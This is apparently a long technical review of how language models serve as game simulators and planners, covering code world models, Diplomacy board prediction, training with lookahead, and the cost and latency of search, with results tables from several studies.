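1. A program plays five games with random moves. It records every state, legal action, observation and reward.
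2. Gemini receives the written rules and the recordings. It writes Python functions that list the legal actions, compute the next state, set the odds of chance events, show each player what they can see, and determine when the game ends and who gets what.
3. Another program turns each recorded step into tests. If a recorded move took a piece from one square to another, the code must produce the same result.
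4. When a test fails, Gemini receives the error report and revises the code. The program keeps earlier versions and tends to revise those that pass many tests or have had few revisions. It stops when every test passes or after 500 model calls.
5. Monte Carlo tree search runs 1,000 simulations on the finished code before each move. For games with hidden information, it uses the information-set version.

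Most searches estimated the value of a new position from ten random playouts, so choosing one move could take up to 10,000 playouts. Code can run these quickly, but a language model acting as the simulator would have to generate text for every step of every playout.

Gemini also wrote functions that score positions directly. The recordings contain no correct scores to test them against, so the researchers ran tournaments between the functions inside the simulator Gemini had written. The functions improved play in only two games, bargaining and an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe.

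The search using the written code then played against Gemini, which received the same rules and recordings and chose its own moves. It also played against a search using the game's true code. The table shows results for the five games without hidden information, averaged over playing first and second.

| Game | Model calls to write the code | Correct on new positions | Wins against Gemini, of 200 | Wins by Gemini's forfeit | Against search on the true code |
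|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.0 | 100% | 5, with 195 draws | 0 | All draws |
| Connect Four | 2.0 | 100% | 200 | 3 | Won 48.5%, lost 51.5% |
| Enlarged tic-tac-toe | 2.4 | 100% | 182 | 0 | Won 62.5%, lost 37.5% |
| Chess variant | 5.2 | 100% | 200 | 189 | Won 33.5%, lost 30% |
| Backgammon | 16.8 | 99.93% | 200 | 200 | Won 7.5%, lost 92.5% |

The search on written code matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games. But Gemini lost every backgammon game and nearly every game of the chess variant by forfeit, typically for an illegal move. The players did not get a list of legal moves, so these wins mostly show the value of knowing the rules rather than of looking ahead. Connect Four is much better evidence for the search, which won all 200 games, only three of them by forfeit.

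Playing a search that uses the written simulator against one that uses the game's true code tests the written simulator more directly. The two searches performed about equally well in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and the chess variant. In enlarged tic-tac-toe, the search using the written simulator won more often, probably because only that search had a scoring function.

In Lehrach and colleagues' results, the search using the written code lost more than nine backgammon games in ten, although they describe the two searches as similarly good in all five games. The code made only about one error in 1,500 test positions. The error rate can be this low even if the code always gets a rule wrong in a rare but decisive situation, though the reported figures do not show whether that happened.

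### Gin rummy and the limits of testing

Results were more uneven in games with hidden information. The search on written code earned more than Gemini at bargaining and won 166 of 200 games of Quadranto, an invented game. In Leduc hold'em, it broke even when playing first and won 1.55 chips per game when playing second, with high variance. It lost to Gemini only in Hand of War, an invented card game, by 118 games to 68. It forfeited 50 of the games it lost, so faults in its code may explain much of the gap.

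In gin rummy, Gemini never produced working code. After 500 model calls, the code gave the right result for 78% of the recorded steps and 75% of new ones. Lehrach and colleagues blame the scoring, which has several stages. A player can end the hand by "knocking", and the opponent can then add cards to the knocker's combinations. Both players count their leftover cards, and the knocker takes a penalty if they have the higher count. Murphy (2026) calls the game "just too hard" in a talk on this work, *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*.

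Gin rummy still counts as one of the nine successes because Gemini forfeited 199 of its 200 games. The search on written code forfeited 94% of its games against the search on the true code. It forfeited far less often against a random player, perhaps because random players seldom reach the difficult scoring stage. Each forfeit lost the player 123 points, and these losses account for the whole average score in every pairing.

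The gin rummy code failed tests made from recordings that were already available, so more recordings alone would not have fixed it. In other games, the code passed every test but failed on some new positions. In bargaining, accuracy fell from 100% on the recorded steps to 98.3% on new ones. Five games of random play can easily miss a rare rule. If a situation comes up in one random game out of 20, there is a 77% chance that none of the five recordings contains it. Gemini then has to rely on the written rules, and no test will catch a misreading.

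The tests are weaker still if nobody reveals the hidden cards, even after the game. The recordings then contain only what one player saw, so the main check left is whether the histories that Gemini's sampler generates reproduce those observations. Murphy gives the example of a game that uses a four-sided die. Code with a six-sided die can reproduce every roll in the recordings, so it passes the check, but a third of its simulations use rolls that can't happen.

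Lehrach and colleagues tried this harder version on all five games with hidden information. Hand of War took 338 model calls instead of 144, and Quadranto took 99 instead of 6. In bargaining, the sampler was right on all recorded steps but only 67% of new ones. The resulting agents still roughly matched or beat Gemini. The Hand of War agent did better than before, and the researchers think this may be because Gemini was free to write a simpler version of the hidden state.

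Since so many of these games ended in illegal moves, checking legality alone could prevent many losses. Murphy describes a later system in which a language model picks the moves and code checks only whether each one is legal. If a move is illegal, the model gets feedback and tries again. Because the code doesn't predict the next state, it is easier to write for complicated text games, but the model still has to look ahead by itself. The legality check was correct in all 145 games tested, and with it Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games.

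### Written code against the model's own predictions

*Mind-Studio* compares the two substitutes directly on four Atari games. A language model writes a simulator from a file describing the game's objects, controls and layout, along with recorded steps chosen to include rare events such as collisions. Before each move, the simulator predicts where the player would end up after holding each button for 8 frames, or 16 in Skiing. A second language model uses these predictions to choose the move.

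The researchers replaced the written simulator with two alternatives. In one, the language model that chooses the moves also predicts their results. The other is PoE-World, an earlier system that combines many small written rules. A prediction counts as correct only if it puts the player on exactly the right pixel. The table gives results with Qwen3-Coder choosing the moves, along with its progress with exact previews from the real game.

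| Game | Correct: model's own prediction | Correct: PoE-World | Correct: Mind-Studio | Progress with each, in the same order | Progress with exact previews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 3% | 68% | 95% | 63, 42, 84 points | 21 points |
| Alien | 0% | 48% | 50% | 3, 0, 3 eggs | 3 eggs |
| Skiing | 0% | 17% | 9% | 0, 1, 1 gates | 0 gates |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2% | 0.3% | 49% | 5, 5, 5 of 8 goals | 5 of 8 goals |

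Written code predicted movement far better than the model did. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model's predictions were right 99% of the time when the player stood still and never when the player moved left or right. Such a predictor has decent average accuracy but fails on the actions needed to make progress.

The better predictions did not clearly improve play. In Montezuma's Revenge, all three sources and exact previews led to the same five goals. In Assault, exact previews led to the lowest score, which suggests that chance has a large effect on a single playthrough. Across all the games and five models choosing the moves, the more accurate of two sources led to more progress in 16 of 56 comparisons, the same progress in 28, and less in 12.

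Results also depend on which model reads the previews. With exact previews, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed all eight goals in Montezuma's Revenge, while Qwen3-Coder completed only five. Gemini completed all eight even with the inaccurate predictions, so the inaccuracy apparently did not limit that model.

### Predicting the next Diplomacy board

In these Atari games, one player acts and the program controls everything else. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, from October 2026, tests what happens when other people's decisions also shape the result. It uses records of Diplomacy, a game in which seven players move armies and fleets on a map of Europe at the same time. If two armies of equal strength move to the same province, neither gets in, so the outcome of one player's order often depends on another player's order.

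The researchers replayed 33,279 recorded games through an exact rules engine and kept the 99.7% that it reproduced perfectly. They then asked language models to predict the next board in two settings. In the first, the model receives every player's orders and only has to apply the rules. In the second, it receives one player's orders and also has to anticipate the other players' orders, as a real player would.

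Let a be one player's orders, b everyone else's, and s the current board with its history. The probability of the next board s′ is then

P(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of P(b | s, a) × P(s′ | s, a, b).

A simulator computes P(s′ | s, a, b), which is always 0 or 1 under the rules of Diplomacy. P(b | s, a) is a forecast of what the other players will do, and a rules engine can't provide it.

The next table shows how often each method got the whole board right, both overall and in movement phases, when the orders interact most. The Qwen model had extra training on either 20,000 or 320,000 examples from recorded games. DipNet is a neural network trained to imitate human players.

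| Method | All orders given | Movement phases | One player's orders given | Movement phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1% | 3.4% | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 10.1% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| Assume every given order succeeds | 51.1% | 4.8% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, 20,000 examples | 65.1% | 30.8% | 20.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, 320,000 examples | 93.8% | 87.7% | 24.4% | 1.9% |
| DipNet guesses the other orders, engine applies the rules | – | – | 24.7% | 0.1% |

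Even when given every order, GPT-6-Sol did worse overall than a simple program that assumes every order succeeds. It did better than the program in movement phases, where many orders fail. Both GPT-6 models ran at low reasoning effort and received neither a map nor a list of legal orders, so these figures probably understate what they can do. Giving GPT-6-Sol the three previous phases as well raised its score from 40.5% to 53.3%.

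Training taught the small Qwen model most of the rules. Going from 20,000 to 320,000 examples raised its score with all orders given by almost 29 points. Using a larger model helped less. With 20,000 examples, a 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 59.7% and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 65.1%. Pretraining on ordinary text also mattered, since the smaller version reached only 32.0% when trained on the same examples from random weights.

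The extra training helped much less with predicting the other players' orders. With one player's orders given, the best score in movement phases stayed below 2%. A low score is partly unavoidable because one wrong unit makes the whole board wrong and people's choices are uncertain. A model that predicted each of 20 independent orders with 90% accuracy would get all 20 right only 12% of the time. DipNet predicted 46% of the other players' orders correctly, against 21% for GPT-6-Sol. Even so, DipNet's predictions and the exact engine together produced the right board only about a quarter of the time.

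A code world model would not close this gap, because even perfect code for Diplomacy would only duplicate the existing engine, which needs the other players' orders as input. When GPT-6-Sol wrote down its guesses at those orders before predicting the board, its score rose from 7.5% to 11.9%. When the engine applied the rules to the same guesses, the score rose to 17.1%, so some of the model's remaining errors came from misapplying the rules and many more came from wrong guesses.

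### Five steps ahead

To plan ahead, a model has to predict each new board from the one it has just predicted. The researchers tested this on 500 stretches of five phases each. Few predicted boards were entirely right by the fifth phase, so they scored that board by its individual units, using an F1 score that penalizes both missing and invented units.

| Model and orders given | Fifth board, starting each step from the true board | Fifth board, starting each step from the model's own prediction |
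|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol, all orders | 96.4% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, all orders | 97.9% | 94.1% |
| GPT-6-Sol, one player's orders | 86.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, one player's orders | 86.5% | 55.4% |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because most units stay where they are in any one phase, so copying the old board unchanged scores 81.5% after a single step. Training on 20,000 examples from recorded games greatly reduced the buildup of errors when all orders were known, but made almost no difference when the model also had to predict what six opponents would do five times in a row.

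DeepMind's board-game model tracked chess positions almost perfectly, but it always knew which move came next.

### Changes that would not have happened

The researchers also checked predictions for orders that nobody gave. For each of 504 recorded movement phases, they picked two players and replaced each one's orders with four alternatives. They asked the models to predict the board under both the original and the altered orders. The engine computed the correct boards, with everyone else's orders unchanged.

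When changing a player's orders made no difference to the next board, Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference 59.6% of the time if it saw only that player's orders. One likely reason is that its two predictions may assume different orders for the opponents. If the model predicts that Germany attacks after the original orders but holds still after the new ones, the new orders will wrongly appear to have stopped the attack. Fixing the opponents' orders across both predictions removes this source of error, as common random numbers do for dice rolls. When Qwen3-8B also saw the opponents' orders, its rate of false changes fell to 29.4%, and its score for predicting real changes rose from 44.3% to 77.3%.

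GPT-6-Sol showed the opposite pattern, predicting false changes in 40.4% of cases without the opponents' orders and 83.3% with them. This is partly because it does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. With the randomness setting at zero, it was consistent in only 3 of 17 groups of identical prompts, while the Qwen models were consistent in all 17. A difference between two of GPT-6-Sol's predictions may therefore have nothing to do with the orders. Written code does not create such differences because it runs the same way every time.

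### Plans that work only inside the model

The researchers then tested whether the predictions could help someone play. DipNet chose the orders for one player and its six opponents. A game counted as a success if, after ten phases, the player had at least as many supply centers (the provinces that decide the game) as it started with. DipNet succeeded 65% of the time when it played directly in the real engine.

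Next, DipNet chose orders on boards predicted by a language model. The researchers saved the player's orders and replayed them in the real engine, where the opponents responded to the true board.

| Model and orders it received | Success inside the model | Success of the same orders in the engine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol, one player's orders | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, one player's orders | 82.8% | 42.2% |
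| GPT-6-Sol, all orders | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, all orders | 55.6% | 50.6% |

Without the opponents' orders, both models made the plans look about twice as successful as they were. That error is more dangerous than random noise because it makes a player more confident in a plan that will fail. The replay would show some loss even with good predictions, since a fixed list of orders cannot adapt when the real board differs from the predicted one.

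The player also chose among candidate plans, and more plans helped only when the model knew everyone's orders. At every movement phase, DipNet proposed up to ten plans, each a set of orders, and the player chose the one with the highest score, which was the predicted number of supply centers plus a small bonus for surviving units. When the opponents' real orders were known, predictions from the smaller Qwen model, trained on 320,000 examples, worked nearly as well as the exact engine. When they were not, the predicted gain from the chosen plan kept growing as the number of plans rose to 32, but the real gain did not.

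The good result depends on knowing the opponents' orders, which a player would not have. The researchers could supply them only because DipNet always makes the same choice on the same board. In a game against people, a program would have to plan against several likely sets of orders, which the study does not test.

### Imagined games as practice

Predictions too unreliable to choose a move can still be useful for training. In one experiment, a small model learned to copy the player's orders from successful games. Some of these games were played in the engine, and others were predicted by the Qwen model, which was given only that player's orders. Each trained player was then tested from the same 200 starting positions.

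| Training games | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 47.5% |
| 1,000 imagined | 43.0% |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined | 53.5% |
| 2,000 real | 54.0% |
| 2,000 imagined | 47.5% |
| 1,000 real, starting from the Qwen predictor trained on 320,000 examples | 59.5% |

Adding imagined games to real ones helped about as much as adding more real ones. With only 200 test games, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The best player started from a model trained to predict boards, which suggests that learning how the game works first made it easier to learn which orders to give. DipNet, which the models were trained to imitate, succeeded 61% of the time.

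### A market with no rules to write down

Diplomacy at least has an engine for checking predictions. The same study used Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events by trading shares whose prices reflect the odds. No program can compute the next price from the recorded trades, because the price also depends on offers and beliefs missing from the records.

The models predicted whether a price would rise, fall or stay the same over an hour. GPT-6-Sol was right 54.6% of the time when given every trader's orders and 48.5% when given only one trader's. Qwen3-8B, trained on 20,000 examples, scored 65.5% and 60.2%. LightGBM, a conventional statistical program trained on all 687,000 examples, did slightly better, at 68.8% and 61.4%.

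Other people's actions mattered less here than in Diplomacy, mainly because the test focused on moments when one trader placed a large order. Knowing everyone else's orders improved the smaller Qwen model's accuracy by about one point at those moments, but by about 22 points when the trader did nothing. A model's forecast is therefore most useful to someone whose own action largely determines the result.

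The researchers also removed or reversed a trader's orders, but they could only compare the predictions with average price movements in past data, because nobody can rerun the market to see what would have happened.

### Using forecasts as hints

An agent can also use a model's forecasts without treating them as accurate. *MENSA* (Chang, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) has the model write out its next action, then imagine the later actions and their results. The agent uses these imagined results to search its memory for similar situations from earlier attempts, and shows the model what really happened in them. It does not choose its action by comparing the imagined results.

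For example, a model asked to make sugar water might forecast pouring water into a cup. Searching memory with that forecast retrieves a past attempt in which the agent first had to turn on the sink. The forecast can retrieve the right memory even if its details are wrong. With GPT-4o-mini, the method scored 15.8 points higher than the previous best agent, SSO, in ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments, and 40 points higher in the dungeon game NetHack. SSO builds its memory in much the same way, so using forecasts to search that memory probably accounts for a good part of the gain.

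In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues let the model simulate and score possible actions, but use experience to correct it. After each attempt, the agent extracts short facts about the game and keeps those that help predict what happened. The model then uses these facts to propose actions, predict their results and evaluate the resulting positions. In ALFWorld and versions of two small grid games, search with these facts earned more reward than the same kind of search without them. The agent needs several attempts at a similar task to collect the facts, so the method offers little help with a decision that comes up only once.

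## What search costs and when it pays

A simulator can usually run thousands of steps for less than the price of one call to a language model. Search becomes expensive when it needs the model's opinion at every position, and slow when each opinion has to wait for the one before it. The cost of one game is roughly

M × (x·p + y·q) + N·s + H·w + E/G.

- M is the number of model calls. Each call reads x tokens at price p and writes y tokens at price q.
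- N is the number of simulator steps, and s is the price of one step.
- H is the number of hours spent waiting, and w is what an hour's delay costs.
- E is the cost of the engineering work, spread over G games.

The last term is easy to overlook. If an engineer spends ten hours connecting a game to a search program, at $100 an hour, the work costs $1,000. That adds $100 to the cost of each game if the program plays ten games, and ten cents if it plays 10,000.

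Wei and colleagues propose measuring computation instead of money. They count about two operations per model parameter for every token, separately for the model that proposes steps and the model that scores them, then add the computation used to check answers. A scoring model with 70 billion parameters therefore uses nearly nine times as much computation per token as one with 8 billion. *MyAG* (2026), a framework for building agents, also records the cost of the model separately from the cost of acting in the environment.

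### A game at October 2026 prices

Suppose a game lasts 40 moves and, before each move, a program looks three moves ahead, considering five options at each step. Each search reaches 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 states. If a language model spends 500 tokens on each state, the search takes 77,500 tokens per move and 3.1 million per game.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost half as much. Output costs five times as much as input, so the price of a state depends on how the 500 tokens divide between the two. A state with 400 input tokens and 100 output tokens costs 0.36 cents on Opus 5.5.

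One-step lookahead needs five simulator runs and one model call per move. The call is longer because the model reads all five results, so the table assumes 900 tokens read and 100 written.

When the model writes its own simulator, nearly all the model calls come before play. Lehrach and colleagues needed between 2 and 17 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro for games without hidden information. The table uses their figure for backgammon, 16.8 calls, and assumes 10,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens per call.

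| Method | Model calls | Tokens | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40 per game | 20,000 per game | $0.14 | $0.07 |
| One-step lookahead | 40 per game | 40,000 per game | $0.22 | $0.11 |
| Model handles every state, three moves deep | 6,200 per game | 3.1 million per game | $22.32 | $11.16 |
| Model writes the simulator | 16.8 in total | 252,000 in total | $2.35 | $1.18 |

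The written simulator costs less than three-move search starting with the first game, and less than one-step lookahead starting with the eleventh. At the same rates, the 500 calls Gemini made for gin rummy would cost $70, and they did not produce working code.

The quality of play differs between these methods because the written simulator allows a much deeper search than one-step lookahead. An existing game engine allows the same low-compute search with no risk of mistakes in the rules.

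Computer time is cheap compared with using the model. Anthropic charges five cents an hour to run code in a container, after a free allowance. Handling one state with Opus 5.5 costs 0.36 cents, which would pay for more than four minutes of container time.

A program can therefore save money by requesting fewer scores from the model. With an exact simulator and minimax, only the 125 final positions need scores. Alpha–beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the choice, can reduce that number to as few as 29 if the program examines the best moves first.

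Prompt caching also lowers the cost by storing text that many calls share, such as the rules of the game. If the rules add 2,000 tokens to each of the 155 calls, they cost $1.24 per move on Opus 5.5 without caching and about seven cents with it. Anthropic also halves its prices for work that can wait, which suits producing training games but not playing a live match.

Letting the model reason at every state raises the cost of search. If each call wrote 2,000 tokens instead of 100, the three-move search would cost $258 per game.

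### Time and energy

How long a search takes depends on how many calls run at once. If a call takes two seconds, 155 calls in a row take more than five minutes per move. Running the calls at each level of the tree in parallel cuts this to six seconds. Monte Carlo tree search is harder to speed up this way because it uses the result of one simulation to choose the next. PokéChamp lost about a third of its online games by running out of time, so delay can be a bigger problem than the price of tokens.

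The environment can also be the slow part. *Timely Machine* (2026) adds the time spent generating text and using tools at each step, so a longer time limit does not always allow more reasoning. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, found that the model took 69% of the total time on average and tools took 30%. A page in a locally hosted online store loaded in 20 milliseconds, while a Wikipedia lookup took 1.2 seconds.

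They ran several kinds of agent with Meta's Llama 3.1 models. LATS, the tree search that takes its states from the real environment, made 71 model calls per request on average. Reflexion retries a task after writing notes on its mistakes. The next table shows the most accurate settings they found on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Seconds per request | Watt-hours per request |
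|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, one chatbot reply | – | 4 | 0.3 |
| 8 billion, Reflexion | 38% | 649 | 41.5 |
| 8 billion, LATS | 80% | 381 | 22.8 |
| 70 billion, one chatbot reply | – | 6 | 2.6 |
| 70 billion, Reflexion | 67% | 720 | 348.4 |
| 70 billion, LATS | 82% | 306 | 158.5 |

The small model with LATS came within two percentage points of the large model's accuracy and used a seventh of the energy. Each accuracy figure comes from 50 questions, so two points is one question. The chatbot replies were to ordinary user messages rather than HotpotQA questions, so comparing agents with them shows how much more energy an agent uses but not how much accuracy it gains.

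Extra time soon improved accuracy less. Reflexion first gained four points of accuracy from about 9 more seconds per request, but a later gain of the same size took another 270 seconds. Widening the search worked better. When LATS tried 16 options at each step instead of one, accuracy rose by 14.4 points and the average time fell by 196 seconds, because the search found good answers sooner. The wider search sends many requests at once, so it needs more memory and spare capacity.

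In the original tests of LATS on HotpotQA with GPT-3.5, each successful search used about 173,000 tokens. A version of Tree of Thoughts with the same tools used about 210,000. At Opus 5.5's rates, 173,000 tokens would cost between $0.69 and $3.47, depending on how many are output. Tree of Thoughts is much cheaper on the Game of 24, where the 5,500 tokens it generates per puzzle would cost 11 cents, plus the cost of the input.

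### Comparisons at equal cost

Search may beat a single attempt only because it uses more computation. A fair test compares search with repeated sampling, longer reasoning or a stronger model, using the same amount of computation for each.

Repeated sampling is a hard baseline for search to beat because its results improve steadily with more samples, which can be drawn in parallel. *StarOR* (2026) measured it on OptMATH, a set of optimization problems that the model solves by writing code. The method runs the code from every attempt and returns the most common result.

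| Attempts | Accuracy | Tokens written | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 8,600 | 37 |
| 8 | 20.3% | 36,100 | 63 |
| 32 | 24.9% | 141,800 | 104 |

Going from 2 attempts to 32 doubled the accuracy. It took 16 times as many tokens but less than three times as long.

Search has beaten repeated sampling in some tests with equal numbers of attempts. In the original LATS experiments, 250 separate attempts per question reached 42% accuracy on HotpotQA, while 50 rounds of search with five options each reached 63%. But the agent received feedback on whether each answer was correct, which a real user could not provide. Kim and colleagues built on the original code, so their accuracy figures may also depend on this feedback.

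*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) compares the two approaches on research ideas for training a small language model. GPT-5 proposed 80 ideas per round, and a program tested them. After the first round, GPT-5 was given the earlier results in the search, while in the alternative it kept sampling ideas independently. The search was ahead from the second round on. The feedback came from real experiments, so the result is stronger evidence for using feedback than for building a tree.

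The advantage was smaller in *Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization* (2025). With three attempts at each of 100 problems, tree search solved 82% and ordinary generation 78%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Tree search also used more tokens, at 64,584 per problem. Reusing search results from earlier problems cut that to 19,595 with almost the same quality.

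Other comparisons went against search. Ugadiarov and colleagues found that their standard tree search only matched repeated sampling while using about five times as many tokens. Chen, White and colleagues found that, with realistic evaluators, their tree search was far slower than re-ranking and no more accurate.

There is less evidence on stronger models. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the small Llama model with LATS beat the large one with Reflexion by 13 points while using a fifteenth of the energy. They do not report a score for the large model with one long answer, which is the comparison a buyer would most want.

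For games with an exact simulator, the main experiments don't establish whether search is a better use of computation than the alternatives. Schultz and colleagues compare their chess model with and without search, but not with a larger model that uses the same computation. PokéChamp and the agents with written simulators faced opponents that used very different amounts of computation. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) also leaves a comparison of tree search and evolutionary search at matched budgets to future work.

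### Whether reasoning models make outside search unnecessary

Handling 155 states with Opus 5.5 would cost 56 cents, which could instead buy a single answer with about 27,800 tokens of reasoning. The top-rated chess model in Game Arena used fewer tokens than that per turn. On the Game of 24, reasoning within one answer already works better than Tree of Thoughts and costs less.

DeepSeek's experience supports the same conclusion. In its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek reported that Monte Carlo tree search had not worked well in training. It instead used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for correct final answers, and R1 learned to check and revise its own work.

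However, DeepSeek searched over written reasoning, where no engine could supply the next state, so its failure is weak evidence about search with an exact simulator.

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Dyna-Mind*, tested R1 on two games that show the difference. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes to marked places on a small grid, and ALFWorld is a text game of household tasks. A separate language model scored R1's predicted states from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the real ones.

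| Game | R1's prediction score | Games R1 solved | Games solved with real lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.93 | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| ALFWorld | 0.36 | 62.5% | 87.7% |

R1 needed no simulator in Sokoban, where its predictions were nearly always right. In ALFWorld, its predictions were often wrong, and a system using weaker models with real lookahead had a success rate 25 points higher.

Some of that gap may come from access to hidden information rather than better prediction, since lookahead in ALFWorld also reveals what closed containers hold. Besides correct states, the lookahead system also had the advantage of models trained to propose and rate actions.

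Newer models track positions better than R1, which is nearly two years old, but GPT-6-Sol at low reasoning effort still got most Diplomacy boards wrong when given every player's orders. An exact engine removes those errors using little compute. Reasoning remains useful for what the engine cannot supply, such as guessing an opponent's plans or judging an unfinished position.

### Moving the search into training

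A developer can spend compute on search once, during training, and then run the model without search. Yu and colleagues do this with Dyna-Mind, which trains Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, in two stages.

1. At each state, a model plays several continuations in the real game: 16 of up to five moves in Sokoban, or 24 of up to two moves in ALFWorld. A second model rates them, and a third combines them into one written analysis that ends in a choice. The small model learns to write such analyses from about 200 successful games of each kind.
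2. The small model then practices by reinforcement learning. In part of this practice, the program carries out the model's plan, shows it the real states that followed and asks it to correct its analysis. The model learns from these corrections and from whether it completed the task.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Tokens per turn | Sokoban | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1× | 25.8% | 35.4% |
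| Trained on R1's reasoning | 24× | 72.5% | 59.4% |
| Trained on real lookahead | 2× | 71.9% | 78.9% |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning added | 2.1× | 79.1% | 87.0% |
| With Dyna-Mind's second stage instead | 1.9× | 82.5% | 92.5% |

Learning from real lookahead produced much shorter reasoning and better ALFWorld results than learning from R1. The final model solved 89.1% of ALFWorld games in unfamiliar settings, but its success rate in Sokoban fell to 70.1% on larger boards.

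Better simulation may explain only part of the gain. In ALFWorld, the final model's prediction score was 0.43, not far above R1's 0.36, yet its success rate was 30 points higher. The training probably also taught it other useful things, such as where to look for an object.

The method is worthwhile only if the model plays often enough to justify the training. Practice is quick in a text game, but each attempt at a task on AndroidWorld, a simulated phone, took 15 to 20 minutes, so Yu and colleagues shortened the training there. The final, larger model completed 40.7% of new tasks of familiar types and 22.9% of tasks of unfamiliar types.

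### Drafting actions ahead

*LEAP* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces waiting time while leaving the decisions to a large model. A small model quickly drafts the next few actions and tries them in a copy of the environment. The large model then chooses an action at each of the resulting states in parallel. The program keeps the drafted actions until one differs from the large model's choice, then uses that choice instead.

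When tools are fast, the speedup is approximately c / (β + D), where c is the average number of actions completed per round, β is the time spent waiting for the large model, and D is the time spent drafting. Both times are measured in ordinary steps of the large model.

Suppose the small model drafts two actions and gets each right 64% of the time. A round then completes 1 + 0.64 + 0.64² = 2.05 actions on average. If waiting takes as long as 1.1 ordinary steps and drafting takes as long as 0.16, the agent runs 2.05 / 1.26 = 1.63 times as fast.

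Xu and colleagues measured speedups of 1.10 to 1.63 times with a draft model of 0.6 billion parameters. Before training, the draft model's actions matched those of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B 2% to 25% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Training it on the large model's past actions raised the match rate to between 64% and 75%. A draft model of 4 billion parameters usually had a higher match rate, but on some tasks it drafted so slowly that the agent was no faster.

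The method saves time but not model calls, because the program discards the large model's work after the first mismatch. It also transfers poorly. A draft model trained on one planning benchmark matched the large model on only 23% to 30% of actions in another.

These tests used planning and software tools, not games. In a game against an opponent, the small model would also have to predict the opponent's replies between its own actions, and one wrong prediction would make the later drafts useless.

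### Using a strategy computed in advance

*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces search during play with a near-equilibrium strategy for the whole game, computed beforehand with a version of counterfactual regret minimization. At each decision, the language model receives the strategy's probability for each action, an estimate of the opponent's style and, when a similar situation has come up before, a short note on what it may have overlooked. The model can follow the strategy or depart from it to exploit the opponent.

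The table gives results for a small version of Liar's Dice, a bluffing game in which a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. Each player played 360 games against six kinds of opponent.

| Player | Tokens per game | Model calls per game | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 3,265 | 4.2 | 0.217 |
| Precomputed strategy alone | 0 | 0 | 0.367 |
| Language model shown the strategy | 6,251 | 7.3 | 0.394 |
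| SAGE | 10,837 | 4.9 | 0.494 |
| Agent-Pro, which reviews past failures | 48,236 | 8.3 | 0.472 |
| ReTA, which looks ahead in text | 109,464 | 43.0 | 0.286 |
| Hypothetical Minds, which models the opponent | 543,649 | 17.6 | 0.472 |

SAGE scored higher than ReTA with a tenth as many tokens. Chance could easily explain its lead over Agent-Pro and Hypothetical Minds, so its clear advantage over those two is using fewer tokens. The precomputed strategy uses no language model and still beats ReTA. SAGE outscores that strategy by about two standard errors.

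The token counts exclude the computation needed for the strategy, which is manageable for these small games but very large for full-size poker. When Chen and colleagues replaced the strategy with a Monte Carlo search in Leduc hold'em, average winnings fell from 1.139 to 0.842 chips per game, compared with 0.778 for the language model alone.

SAGE also lost to a simpler version of itself, a language model that saw only the precomputed strategy, by an average of 2.97 chips per game over 60 games of Leduc hold'em. Adjusting to an opponent's style can win more from predictable players, but it gives up some of the protection of an equilibrium strategy.

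### When another simulation is worth its price

Using the same amount of compute for every decision wastes it on easy ones. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) samples several possible actions at each step and uses more compute only when they differ. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) adds a gate that turns search on or off at each step.

The value of more simulation depends on the stakes, the gap between the two leading options and the uncertainty about that gap. Suppose a win is worth W dollars, the best option leads the next by d in estimated chance of winning, and the error in that estimate is normally distributed with standard deviation s. Learning for certain which option is better would then be worth

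W × s × [φ(d/s) − (d/s) × Φ(−d/s)],

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the probability of falling below a given point on it. With W = $10 and s = 0.1, the formula gives these values:

| Lead of the best option | Value of settling the choice |
|---|---|
| None | 40 cents |
| 5 percentage points | 20 cents |
| 10 percentage points | 8 cents |
| 30 percentage points | 0.04 cents |

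A three-move search at 56 cents per move would not be worth its cost in any of these cases. With a lead of 30 points, even one more model call at 0.36 cents would cost too much. A close decision does not always justify more computation either. If two options are already known to be almost equal, s is near zero and the program can pick either one.

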